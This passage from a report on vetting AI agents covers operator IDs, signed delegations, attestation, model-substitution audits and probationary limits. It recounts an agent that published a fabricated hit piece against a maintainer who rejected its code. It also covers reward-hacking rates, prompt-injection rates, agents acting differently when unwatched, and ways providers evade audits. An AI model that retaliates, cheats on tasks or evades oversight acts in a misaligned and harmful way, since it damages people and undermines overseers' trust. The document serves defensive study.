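Like entry fees, the paperwork burdens small operators most. Determined fraudsters can still use stolen documents, set up new companies or pay someone for the use of their name. Chan and colleagues (2024) add that someone with a valid ID can buy goods and pass them on, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor, which they say is hard to track or prevent. People may hesitate to lend the ID itself, since the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. Theft can be worse, because the victim may be accused of something a stranger's agent did. Chan and colleagues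 therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

The company that does the checking may also do it badly. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites and often skipped the checks it claimed to carry out. In a 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite, Edelman found that sites with a seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dubious sites may have had the most to gain from buying a seal, and a badge for agent operators could attract dubious operators in the same way.

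### Signed requests and delegated credentials

Signed web requests attach proof of the sender to every message, so a community doesn't have to rely on a registration check to know who sent an order a month later. The operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs the contents of each request with the matching private key. If someone changes an order from ten planks to a hundred in transit, the signature no longer matches. The request can also include the time and a number that is valid only once, so that an eavesdropper can't send the same order again.

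According to Loosemore, some agents that run in cloud browsers already sign their requests. *Provable Authority* (2026), a paper on checking who may approve a transaction, reports that Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

A signed order may still be one that the furniture maker never allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that shows what the agent's user has permitted. It extends OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons:

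1. The furniture maker's purchasing manager signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed digital token identifying the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent.
3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the manager has withdrawn it.
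4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace, which verifies them before accepting an order.

An operator's delegation might allow its agent to buy up to $20,000 of timber a month until the end of June. The marketplace could then reject the agent's order for a delivery van without contacting anyone. The gatekeeper may set tighter limits than the operator's.

South and colleagues recommend writing the core permissions as fixed rules that ordinary software can enforce, because a language model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data". A model could draft the rules from plain English for the manager to approve. But the manager might miss a mistake or, if there are too many requests, start approving them without reading them.

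Payment systems can narrow an agent's permission to a single transaction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of that transaction, so nobody can reuse it for a different purchase. Shared budgets need another safeguard, because ten buyers who check the same $20,000 limit at once may each find it unspent. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential.

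Agents may also pass work to other agents. If the purchasing agent hires a freight agent, South and colleagues propose that the freight agent reply with a structured statement of how it interprets its permissions. The manager or the purchasing agent then approves the statement and keeps a record.

A delegation is only as reliable as the identity behind it. South and colleagues allow the person to be identified by an email account, in which case even an elaborate credential only links the agent to that account. A thief who steals the agent's private key can act as the agent until someone revokes the credential. An attacker without the key could still use hidden text on a supplier's page to trick the agent into ordering the wrong goods. The order would carry a genuine signature, though the spending limit would still cap the loss.

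The credential could also help to settle disputes. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a company may have to honour a deal if the other side reasonably believed that the company's representative was allowed to make it. It is unclear how this applies to AI agents, but a signed delegation would give a court firmer evidence of an agent's authority than appearances would. Companies are unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the software. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it was not liable for information its website chatbot gave a customer.

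### "Know Your Agent" products

Several companies sell or promote combinations of these checks as "Know Your Agent", a phrase adapted from the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. One example is KYA-OS, a specification that the identity company Vouched donated to an industry group in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels: the first uses existing logins, the second adds delegated credentials that the issuer can revoke, and the third adds permanent audit records. In early demonstrations, verified agents bought goods for consumers, but these purchases do not show how the system performs against fraudsters.

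No product of this kind can check an agent that hides, for example by working through its user's own browser, which sends the website the same cookies and device signals as when the person uses it. A marketplace with an interface only for agents can refuse any agent that lacks a credential, but a shop that also serves people through ordinary web pages often can't tell an agent from a person. Loosemore therefore argues that Know Your Agent must also include limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the purchase.

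### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the code was meant to make a minor performance improvement, which the project had listed as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required any new code to involve a human who understood it.

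Shambaugh described what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three later posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent looked up his past contributions and personal information, then published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

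In his first post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh explained that the agent ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can install on a personal computer without registering. He therefore had nobody to complain to, and no company could switch the agent off. He asked the operator to contact him. In a later post, he asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown that they controlled the agent without revealing their name.

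Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the project a social experiment and said they had supervised the agent very little, mostly with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. The database's entry for the case, *Incident 1373* (2026), still lists the deployer as unknown.

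An operator check would have helped after the attack. If GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, had had the operator's verified identity on file, it could have contacted them the same day and barred any other agents they ran. Shambaugh would have known whom to sue if he had wanted to. An identified operator might also have supervised the agent more closely, though this is speculation.

The check would probably not have kept the agent out. Shambaugh reports nothing to suggest that the operator had a bad record, and a passport would not have shown the agent's instructions, which included "Don't stand down" and called it a "scientific programming God". Even a ban from matplotlib would not have prevented the article, because the agent published it on its own website.

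Knowing who operates an agent gives a community someone to hold responsible, but it does not show that the agent is safe. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent with a valid identity can still lie about its abilities to win work. The ANS project's page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, makes the same distinction and leaves each application to decide what an identified agent may do.

### The cost to privacy

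After the attack, Shambaugh called for policies that would make agents traceable to their operators. These policies would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. A permanent ID also lets outsiders follow an agent from site to site, much as cookies track web users. A rival could see which materials the furniture maker's agent buys and work out what the furniture maker plans to build. With the OpenID Connect design, the identity provider can see which services each agent uses. An ANS registration stays public because nobody can delete entries from the log.

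One reply is selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove one fact from a credential without revealing the rest. For example, the purchasing agent could prove that a registered company operates it without naming the company. The agent could also use a different pseudonym in each marketplace so that outsiders can't easily combine its records, but this would make it harder to warn other marketplaces about a cheat. Delivery details may still reveal the company, and a marketplace that learns its name can pass it on.

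Another option is to hold the operator's identity in escrow. A trusted intermediary verifies the operator and keeps the name on file, while the marketplace sees only a pseudonym. The intermediary reveals the name under agreed conditions, such as a court order, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The blind signatures described earlier offer more privacy, but with them the intermediary never learns which operator holds which pseudonym, so it can't tell a supplier whom to sue.

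Escrow would have suited the Rathbun case fairly well, because the operator could have stayed anonymous to the public while GitHub passed on Shambaugh's complaint. But a store of real names attracts hackers, and a government could force the intermediary to hand it over. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds.

The loss of privacy is easier to justify where an agent could do serious harm. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly for activities such as large payments and contacting people, and say that services should still admit agents without one. By this reasoning, a discussion site might accept an email address. The timber marketplace might require company verification only from suppliers who take payment in advance.

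People who run agents on their own computers also need a way to get IDs. Otherwise, they may have to rent an agent from a large company to get in. The same paper suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates. Let's Encrypt keeps its certificates free by checking only that the applicant controls the domain, so a similar service for agents would probably not verify the operator's legal identity.

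## Checking what the agent is made of

Two agents from equally respectable companies can behave very differently if they run on different models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly compares how models behave as agents. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without really doing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. On the timber marketplace, a supplier's agent might have to inspect photographs of each load before it ships, and an agent running on a model that cheats could report an inspection it never did.

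The ranking changes with the kind of misbehaviour. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers got control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The operators of a marketplace where agents read each other's messages would probably care about both tests.

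### What a declaration should cover

These figures are useful to a gatekeeper only if it knows which model an applicant runs. The simplest way to find out is to require applicants to declare their agent's parts, though there is no settled list of what to include. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025), a draft internet standard, describes an "agent manifest" of models, tools and policies. Another draft, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), has fields for the model, its training data, how long the agent keeps data and which services it may call, but leaves the agent's instructions to future work. A fuller declaration for the furniture maker's purchasing agent would have six items.

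| Item | Example | What the gatekeeper learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | A named model, with the release date and any compression | Which published test results apply |
| Surrounding software | An open-source harness, version 2.3 | Known security flaws, and whether a person must approve some steps |
| Instructions | The budget and the grades of timber to accept | What the operator asked for, and whether it conflicts with the community's rules |
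| Tools | Catalogue search, ordering, payment | How much harm the agent could do; without a payment tool it can't spend money |
| Memory | Six months of prices and supplier records | What the agent might carry from one customer to another, and where an attacker could plant false records |
| Update policy | New model versions after a week's notice | How long the declaration will stay accurate |

The exact version matters because companies often run a cheaper copy of a model under the same name. A common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory.

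Many declarations in use today come with no evidence. In Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents work together, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing what it can do. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACAPTCHA* that neither the protocol nor its registry requires proof of these claims.

An operator can also make a false declaration in good faith. Many firms buy access to models through resellers, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-source model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 17 resellers in which 45.8% of the connections tested failed an identity check. If the furniture maker had bought from one of these resellers, it would have named the wrong model without knowing it.

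### Signed manifests

A manifest is a declaration that software can check. It relies on cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints like the one that exposes changes to the ANS log. Changing one letter of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

The furniture maker would hash its agent's instructions, harness and tool code, then sign the list of hashes with the key that the marketplace has tied to the company. If a supplier later complains that the agent misled it, the marketplace can ask for the instructions and hash them again. A matching hash shows that they are the ones the company declared. If the harness is open source, the marketplace can hash the published version itself, so a single review of that version covers every applicant that uses it.

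But a hash shows only that a file is unchanged, and the file may have been dangerous from the start. The signature also doesn't show that the operator runs these files. The furniture maker, for example, could submit the manifest of a cautious agent and send a reckless one to the marketplace.

Rented models are another gap. The furniture maker never sees the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because they stay on the AI company's servers. It can't hash them, so it can only give the model's name. Messous proposes that the gatekeeper check this name against a signed endorsement from the model's provider. The endorsement alone would not show that the agent's requests go to that model.

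### Remote attestation

Remote attestation addresses the second weakness, that an operator may declare one program and run another. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, explains that an ordinary secure connection confirms the other side's network identity but gives no assurance about its software. With attestation, a chip in the operator's computer vouches for the software. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter from outside. In outline, the exchange goes as follows:

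1. The marketplace sends the agent a fresh random number.
2. The chip has already hashed the software that started inside the sealed area. That software has in turn hashed the agent's code, its settings and, if the model runs there too, the model's weights. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.
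4. The marketplace checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, using the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks the random number, to rule out an old report.
5. The marketplace compares the measurements with the hashes in the manifest. If they match, the declared software is what is running.

The order of the measurements matters because an agent could lie about itself. In Messous's design, each layer measures the one above it, starting from the hardware, so the agent never reports its own hash. The marketplace also has to tie the report to the current connection. Otherwise, an operator could pass along a report from a well-behaved agent on another machine.

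An operator can change an agent's model or tools while it stays connected, so one report at registration is not enough. Jiang and Wang therefore want the other side to be able to demand a new report before any high-impact action, such as a large order. *Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats two runs of the same software as different instances, so each of the furniture maker's forty buyers would need its own report.

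The technique adds a modest delay. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model on one Nvidia processor with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by 15% with a single user, but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. At that higher load, users still waited 16% longer for the first word.

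The bigger obstacle is that the model's provider may have to take part too. If the furniture maker's harness runs in a sealed area but calls a rented model over the internet, the report covers the harness, and perhaps the address it calls, but nothing on the provider's servers. The provider would have to attest those itself, and Cai and colleagues name provider adoption as the main barrier. A small workshop that runs its agent on an old laptop can't produce a report at all. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

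Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the need for special hardware. They let a provider prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. But Cai and colleagues note that the proofs still require substantial computation for large models.

### Statistical tests of the model

If nobody will attest which model an agent runs on, an outsider can still question the agent and compare its answers with those of the declared model. Asking the model its name doesn't work. Cai and colleagues told three models not made by Meta that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often.

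The standard approach comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compared two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the suspect service. Gao et al. asked each source to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages and collected about ten answers per snippet from each. Their test measures how often two answers have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. A significantly lower match rate between sources suggests that the models differ.

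With false alarms limited to 5%, the test typically detected a quantized or otherwise altered model 77.4% of the time. It almost always detected a swap to a completely different model, but missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's original.

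Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could defeat this test. If the provider sent 80% of requests to the genuine model and 20% to a cheaper version, the test did no better than chance. Even without mixing, it caught quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A separate program, trained to recognise each model's writing style, was right about half the time on quantized copies, which is no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

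In a later method that *DiFR* (2025) describes, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The method requires a complete local copy, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only models whose weights are public.

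Both tests have a serious problem with agents, because instructions change what a model writes. Wang and colleagues therefore examine which tools a model picks instead of its wording. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record its choice. With 20 such tasks and 50 tries at each, an audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. They compared the three methods on 36 open models, then added short system prompts to five otherwise unchanged models.

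| Test | What it compares | Pairs of different models caught | False alarms after adding a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Wording | 630 of 630 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | Rank of the answer | 630 of 630 | 8 of 15 |
| AgentProv | Choice of tool | 630 of 630 | 1 of 15 |

The tool test also works on closed models if the auditor can use the company's official service for comparison. It distinguished nine OpenAI models. In Wang and colleagues' trial, a cheap model trained to imitate the genuine one on known questions failed to do so on new ones. Mixing the two models was a more effective way to cheat, as the test missed the substitution once the genuine model handled about half of the requests.

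Wang and colleagues designed their method for customers checking a model service. A gatekeeper's check is harder. The longest prompt they added had about 50 words or word fragments, while a purchasing agent's instructions might fill several pages. The agent also comes with its own tools, which the marketplace can't easily replace. The marketplace would probably have to ask the furniture maker for temporary access to the underlying model, but a dishonest operator could provide access to a good model and use a cheap one for its real work.

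A gatekeeper should treat a failed test as a reason to ask questions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a marketplace that tested 1,000 honest applicants would wrongly flag about 50. Wang and colleagues warn that even a correctly detected difference doesn't prove misconduct, because how a provider sets up a model can also affect its choices.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports an experiment that combined checks on an agent's parts, identity and actions. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid, and tried 14 kinds of attack in two of the organisations. They worded each attack five ways and ran each wording three times. Five models took turns running the agents.

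Nguyen and Husain added the defences one at a time. Without any, the agents stopped 43% of attacks, only because the models sometimes refused to comply. Checking keys raised this to 49%, and checking certificates raised it to 61%. Comparing each agent's model, search tool and instructions with an approved version raised it to 76%. Limits on what agents could do with the databases raised it to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the full system (92%) as without it (91%), and the checks took less than a thousandth of a second per request.

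The check on the agent's parts made the most difference in three attacks.

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a malicious version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the instructions | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, the model swap got through every time because the replacement model did its job and nothing looked suspicious. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, since the attack changes a part and the defence checks whether that part has changed. The check did not help against prompt injection, which the system stopped about half the time with or without it. The choice of model mattered much more there. One model resisted 93% of the injections and two resisted none.

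The main limitation for admission is that, in the simulation, an organisation checked its own agent before that agent answered a request, but didn't check the stranger who sent the request. Nguyen and Husain have released software that does check the sender, but their results don't come from it. The software also relies on a report from the sender's own computer, with no hardware to back it up. The report can expose tampering by someone other than the operator, but a dishonest operator controls the computer and can falsify the report.

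The results also have weaknesses. All the tests ran in a single program, not across a real network. For three of the attacks, including the altered instructions, Nguyen and Husain measured only some of the stages and inferred the rest from how the checks work. On the other 11 attacks, the system's success rate rose from 40% to 80%. Five AI models judged whether each attack had failed, and four of them were also among the models under test. The tested models were old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so the 43% starting point may not apply to current agents.

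### Testing whether the applicant is an agent at all

Some communities need to check whether an applicant is an AI agent at all. A social network for agents, for example, may want to keep out people who pose as agents and simple programs that post automatically. A valid credential doesn't help, because a person, a script and an agent can all hold the same one.

Several developers have built puzzles meant to be hard for people and easy for machines, such as decoding a string of characters. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script can solve these without reasoning. In March 2026 they proposed aCAPTCHA, which reverses the test that websites use to keep bots out. To pass, an agent must take actions, reason about ordinary language and remember earlier steps, all within a time limit.

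The server generates a new scenario in plain English from a random starting number. The applicant has to read it, work out which web address to visit next, and use what it finds there in later rounds. An ordinary script fails because it can't understand the text. A program that only passes messages to a language model can understand the text but can't visit the addresses. A person could do all of this, but not fast enough to pass.

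Xu and colleagues tested a prototype with real agents running on several models. They simulated the humans using models of how quickly people read and decide, so the evidence that real people fail the test is indirect. The test also applies only at entry, so a person could let an agent pass it and then take over the account.

The time limit could exclude agents that are closely supervised. If the furniture maker's agent pauses for a manager's approval before each step, it would run out of time, while an unsupervised agent would pass. The test is therefore a poor fit for a timber marketplace, which has no reason to turn away a slow but careful buyer. It suits agent-only discussion sites better, though even there it only tests capability, and a capable agent may still be a spammer.

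### Known parts and unknown behaviour

Even a complete and truthful declaration would leave the marketplace unsure how the agent will act. A model's cheating rate, for example, depends on the tasks, and neither of the following tests involved buying timber. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, behind four OpenAI models. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, its rate was 11%, the lowest of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

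Reading an agent's instructions isn't enough to predict its behavior either, because a line in the manifest that might well reassure a gatekeeper can coincide with more cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. But in one comparison in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

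Small chances of cheating also add up. Gray Swan warns, in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independently of the others, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

Memory makes an agent's behavior even harder to predict. Two agents with identical manifests can act differently after a month because they have dealt with different suppliers. A hash of the memory would be out of date after the next transaction.

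### The trade-secret objection

Operators have good reasons not to reveal how their agents work. A supplier that saw the furniture maker's instructions could quote the highest price the agent is allowed to pay. A competitor could quickly copy instructions and tools that the furniture maker may have spent months refining. A public list of software versions would also help attackers find agents with known flaws.

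Submitting only hashes protects most of this information but removes much of the benefit. The marketplace can detect changes to the instructions but can't check whether they include orders to deceive suppliers. A hash can also leak a secret if most of the text is predictable. Suppose a standard template contains the line "Never pay more than $__ per cubic metre". Anyone with the hash could fill in each plausible price and hash the result until one matched. The furniture maker can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it.

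The operator can also show the full instructions to an independent reviewer, who signs a statement that the instructions meet the marketplace's rules and attaches their hash. Remote attestation can then show that the agent still uses the same text. Messous's design allows for something similar, with separate specialists checking the hardware, the agent and the model, each of which may belong to a different company. Independent review works only if operators trust the reviewer with their secrets and the marketplace trusts the reviewer's judgement. A marketplace that sells its own timber would be a bad choice of reviewer, since it could exploit the furniture maker's price limits.

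## Setting the limits and the monitoring of a probation

If nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from its parts, a gatekeeper can let it in gradually and watch what it does. The furniture maker's purchasing agent might go through four stages.

| Stage | What the purchasing agent may do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before entry | Complete set tasks with known answers | The marketplace wastes the cost of the tests |
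| Sandbox | Trade with simulated suppliers, using play money | Good results may not carry over to real trading |
| Restricted work | Place small orders with real suppliers | Losses up to the newcomer's limits |
| Full standing | Trade, rate suppliers and vouch for other agents | Losses up to the limits that apply to every member |

Several designs for agents inside a single company use similar stages. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes one in which an agent at first only observes, then writes drafts, all of which a person reviews. Later it proposes actions that need approval, and in the last stage it works alone while a person deals with the exceptions. An agent moves up only if it has a good record and a person agrees, but software moves it down automatically when its work gets worse. The design remains a proposal because its pilot measured the quality of an agent's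 answers and did not test whether the stages prevent harm.

### Tests before entry

A challenge task tests whether an agent can do what its operator claims. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator claims that the agent picks the best quote 95% of the time. The marketplace could test it on 20 past orders for which the best quote is known. An agent that was 95% accurate would get 14 or fewer right only about once in 3,000 tests, so a score of 14 would be strong evidence against the claim. The tasks must be new to the operator, who could otherwise program the answers. A few tasks should contain only quotes that break the buyer's rules, to test whether the agent reports the problem or places an order anyway.

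Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MonoScale*, tested a related idea on teams of agents. Each team had a router, a language model that splits up a job and assigns the pieces to specialised agents. When a new agent joins, the router has only a description to go on and may send it work that it does badly. MonoScale therefore starts with familiarisation tasks:

1. A program writes about 50 tasks aimed at the newcomer's claimed strengths and likely weaknesses.
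2. The router attempts each task four times. It discards any task that fails every time, since the task may be impossible.
3. A language model turns the successes and failures into short written rules about when to use the newcomer and when not to.
4. The router adopts the rules if they fit with what it already knows. Otherwise, it falls back on a rule never to call the newcomer.

The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, documents and other tools. A team of three agents answered 44.8% correctly. Expanding the team to ten agents lowered the score to 42.4% without familiarisation and raised it to 55.2% with it. Without the rules about when not to use an agent, the ten-agent team scored only 40.0%, so those rules were essential. With 50 generic tasks instead of tailored ones, the team scored 48.5%, so a standard entrance exam would have given about half the benefit.

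The tasks took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $19.50 per newcomer. At that price, an operator who registered 1,000 agents would cost the marketplace $19,500. Charging applicants for the test would solve this problem, and the charge would also serve as an entry fee.

None of the newcomers in these experiments tried to deceive anyone. The researchers built faults into some of them, and the team with familiarisation coped with those faults. But Shao and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could poison the evidence the router learns from. A gatekeeper should also check the discarded tasks, because a task that the newcomer always fails can look the same as an impossible one.

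A commercial system already uses a simpler check. Microsoft's *Agent Onboarding Process for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that passes customers' questions to specialised agents. Reviewers compare a new agent's name, description and sample requests with those of existing agents, then try it in a copy of the system that customers don't use. In an evaluation with 26 agents and 2,370 scenarios, the assistant called the right agent 95% of the time. This process prevents confusion between agents but does not test for dishonesty.

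The next stage, the sandbox, shows how an agent deals with others. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test environment in which several organisations' agents interact, because simulated trading partners are only as realistic as the tester's assumptions. They also suggest telling the agent in some runs that it is being tested, and in others that the run is live and nobody is watching. If its behaviour changes, good results in the sandbox are little evidence of how it will behave outside it.

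Even honest results may not hold when conditions change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to current conditions. For example, a trading agent's test results from a calm market are weak evidence of how it will behave in a crash. A purchasing agent that did well while timber prices were stable might do badly in a shortage.

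### What a newcomer may do

The simplest limit is on the number of actions. Reid and colleagues advise operators to set hard caps on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it consumes in total, though they admit choosing the thresholds is difficult. A marketplace can apply the same caps from outside, but it should count all of an operator's newcomers together. Otherwise, an operator with forty new buyers would get forty allowances. A cap can also be a share of activity. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a proposal for agents that help to release software, lets an agent with "narrow autonomy" withdraw a faulty trial release without asking permission, but only if that release handles no more than 20% of traffic.

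A limit on value needs to cap the total as well as each order, because an agent could split a $2,000 purchase into forty orders of $50. The marketplace can also require a person to approve orders above a certain value, or set a clearance period during which the furniture maker can still cancel an order. Both measures slow honest trade.

The marketplace must check these limits when an order takes effect, not just when the agent starts work. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. In Shajari's design, each change in an agent's permissions gets a new number. If the marketplace approved an order under number 41 and the current number is 42, the order fails and needs fresh approval. Shajari tested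 this only with a simulated stockbroker.

Reach covers whom the newcomer can message and what it can write in places that others read. A newcomer that can contact 300 suppliers' agents can try a hidden malicious instruction on all of them. The marketplace could let the purchasing agent request quotes through a standard form and send free text only to suppliers that have replied. The risk lasts longer with shared memory, because one false note about a supplier could mislead every agent that later reads it. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating each memory store as a security boundary, with access controls, checks on what goes in and a record of where each entry came from. A newcomer could read the shared notes but write only to a separate area, and a reviewer could copy anything useful into the shared notes.

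Votes and ratings are easy to restrict because newcomers can do their own work without them. They are also worth restricting because reviewers could easily inflate scores on the ERC-8004 registry. The marketplace could collect newcomers' ratings but leave them out of suppliers' scores. It should still let newcomers report fraud to a person, or suppliers could cheat them without consequence.

A newcomer should not be able to admit others either, because one bad admission could then lead to hundreds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes separate "meta-permissions" that determine which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that is good at its own task may be a poor judge of other agents. It adds that an agent passing on work should hand over only the permissions the work requires. If the purchasing agent hires a freight agent, the freight agent's spending should therefore count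 towards the purchasing agent's cap.

### How much a bad newcomer can cost

Limits and monitoring together determine how much damage a newcomer can do before someone stops it:

exposure = actions before detection × harm per action

Suppose the purchasing agent may place 20 orders a day, each order can do at most $50 of harm, and the marketplace takes six hours to detect a problem and suspend the agent. Six hours is a quarter of a day, so the agent places five orders in that time. The exposure is 5 × $50 = $250.

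A daily cap of 20 orders limits the harm in any six-hour period to $250 only if the agent spreads its orders evenly over the day. A malicious agent could place all 20 orders in the first minute and do $1,000 of harm. If the count resets at midnight, the agent could place 20 orders just before and 20 just after, for a total of $2,000. To keep the exposure at $250, the marketplace has to allow no more than five orders in any six-hour period.

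The price of an order may also understate the harm. A supplier that reserves its last oak for a fake $50 order might turn away a real $3,000 order. A message that leaks a supplier's price list does harm without involving any payment. The formula works best for payments and purchases, where the marketplace can cap the loss.

By the same formula, faster monitoring can give newcomers more freedom. If the marketplace cut its detection time from six hours to one, it could raise the limit from $50 to $300 an order, with orders at the same even pace, without increasing the exposure. A clearance period longer than the detection time would help more, because the marketplace could cancel bad orders before they did most of their harm.

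### What to record and how much to review

The marketplace should record everything a newcomer does on its systems, including quotes, messages, orders and refused requests, along with the limits in force at the time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that record versions, reveal tampering and leave out private data where necessary. The marketplace's log won't show what happens on the furniture maker's own computers. For this, Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign a record of its own agents' actions. A signature stops the organisation from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

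Recording costs little compared with having someone read the records. If a review takes three minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour, it costs $1.50. The table applies this cost to the same agent, which places 20 harmful orders a day at an even pace. The marketplace picks orders for review at random, and the reviewer recognises every harmful order but takes six hours to stop the agent.

| Share of orders reviewed | Review cost per day | Average loss before the agent is stopped | Bad orders needed for a 95% chance that at least one is reviewed |
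|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30.00 | $250 | 1 |
| 50% | $15.00 | $300 | 5 |
| 25% | $7.50 | $400 | 11 |
| 10% | $3.00 | $700 | 29 |
| 5% | $1.50 | $1,200 | 59 |

The $250 exposure therefore applies only if someone reviews every order. If the reviewer checks only 25% of orders, an average of three bad ones get through before the reviewer sees one, and the loss rises to $400. That loss is probably acceptable for one newcomer. With 100 newcomers, reviewing every order would cost $3,000 and take 100 hours of work each day.

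The share of orders reviewed should start high and fall as the newcomer builds up a record. The marketplace might review all of the first 50 orders, half of the next 100, and a quarter from then on. Reviewing the first 150 orders would then cost $150, instead of $225 if all of them were reviewed. The marketplace should always review large or unusual orders and choose the rest unpredictably, so that an agent can't misbehave only when it knows it won't be reviewed. The share should also go back up after a serious problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of add-on skills for agents, suggests that a skill should lose its top level of trust after a single safety violation.

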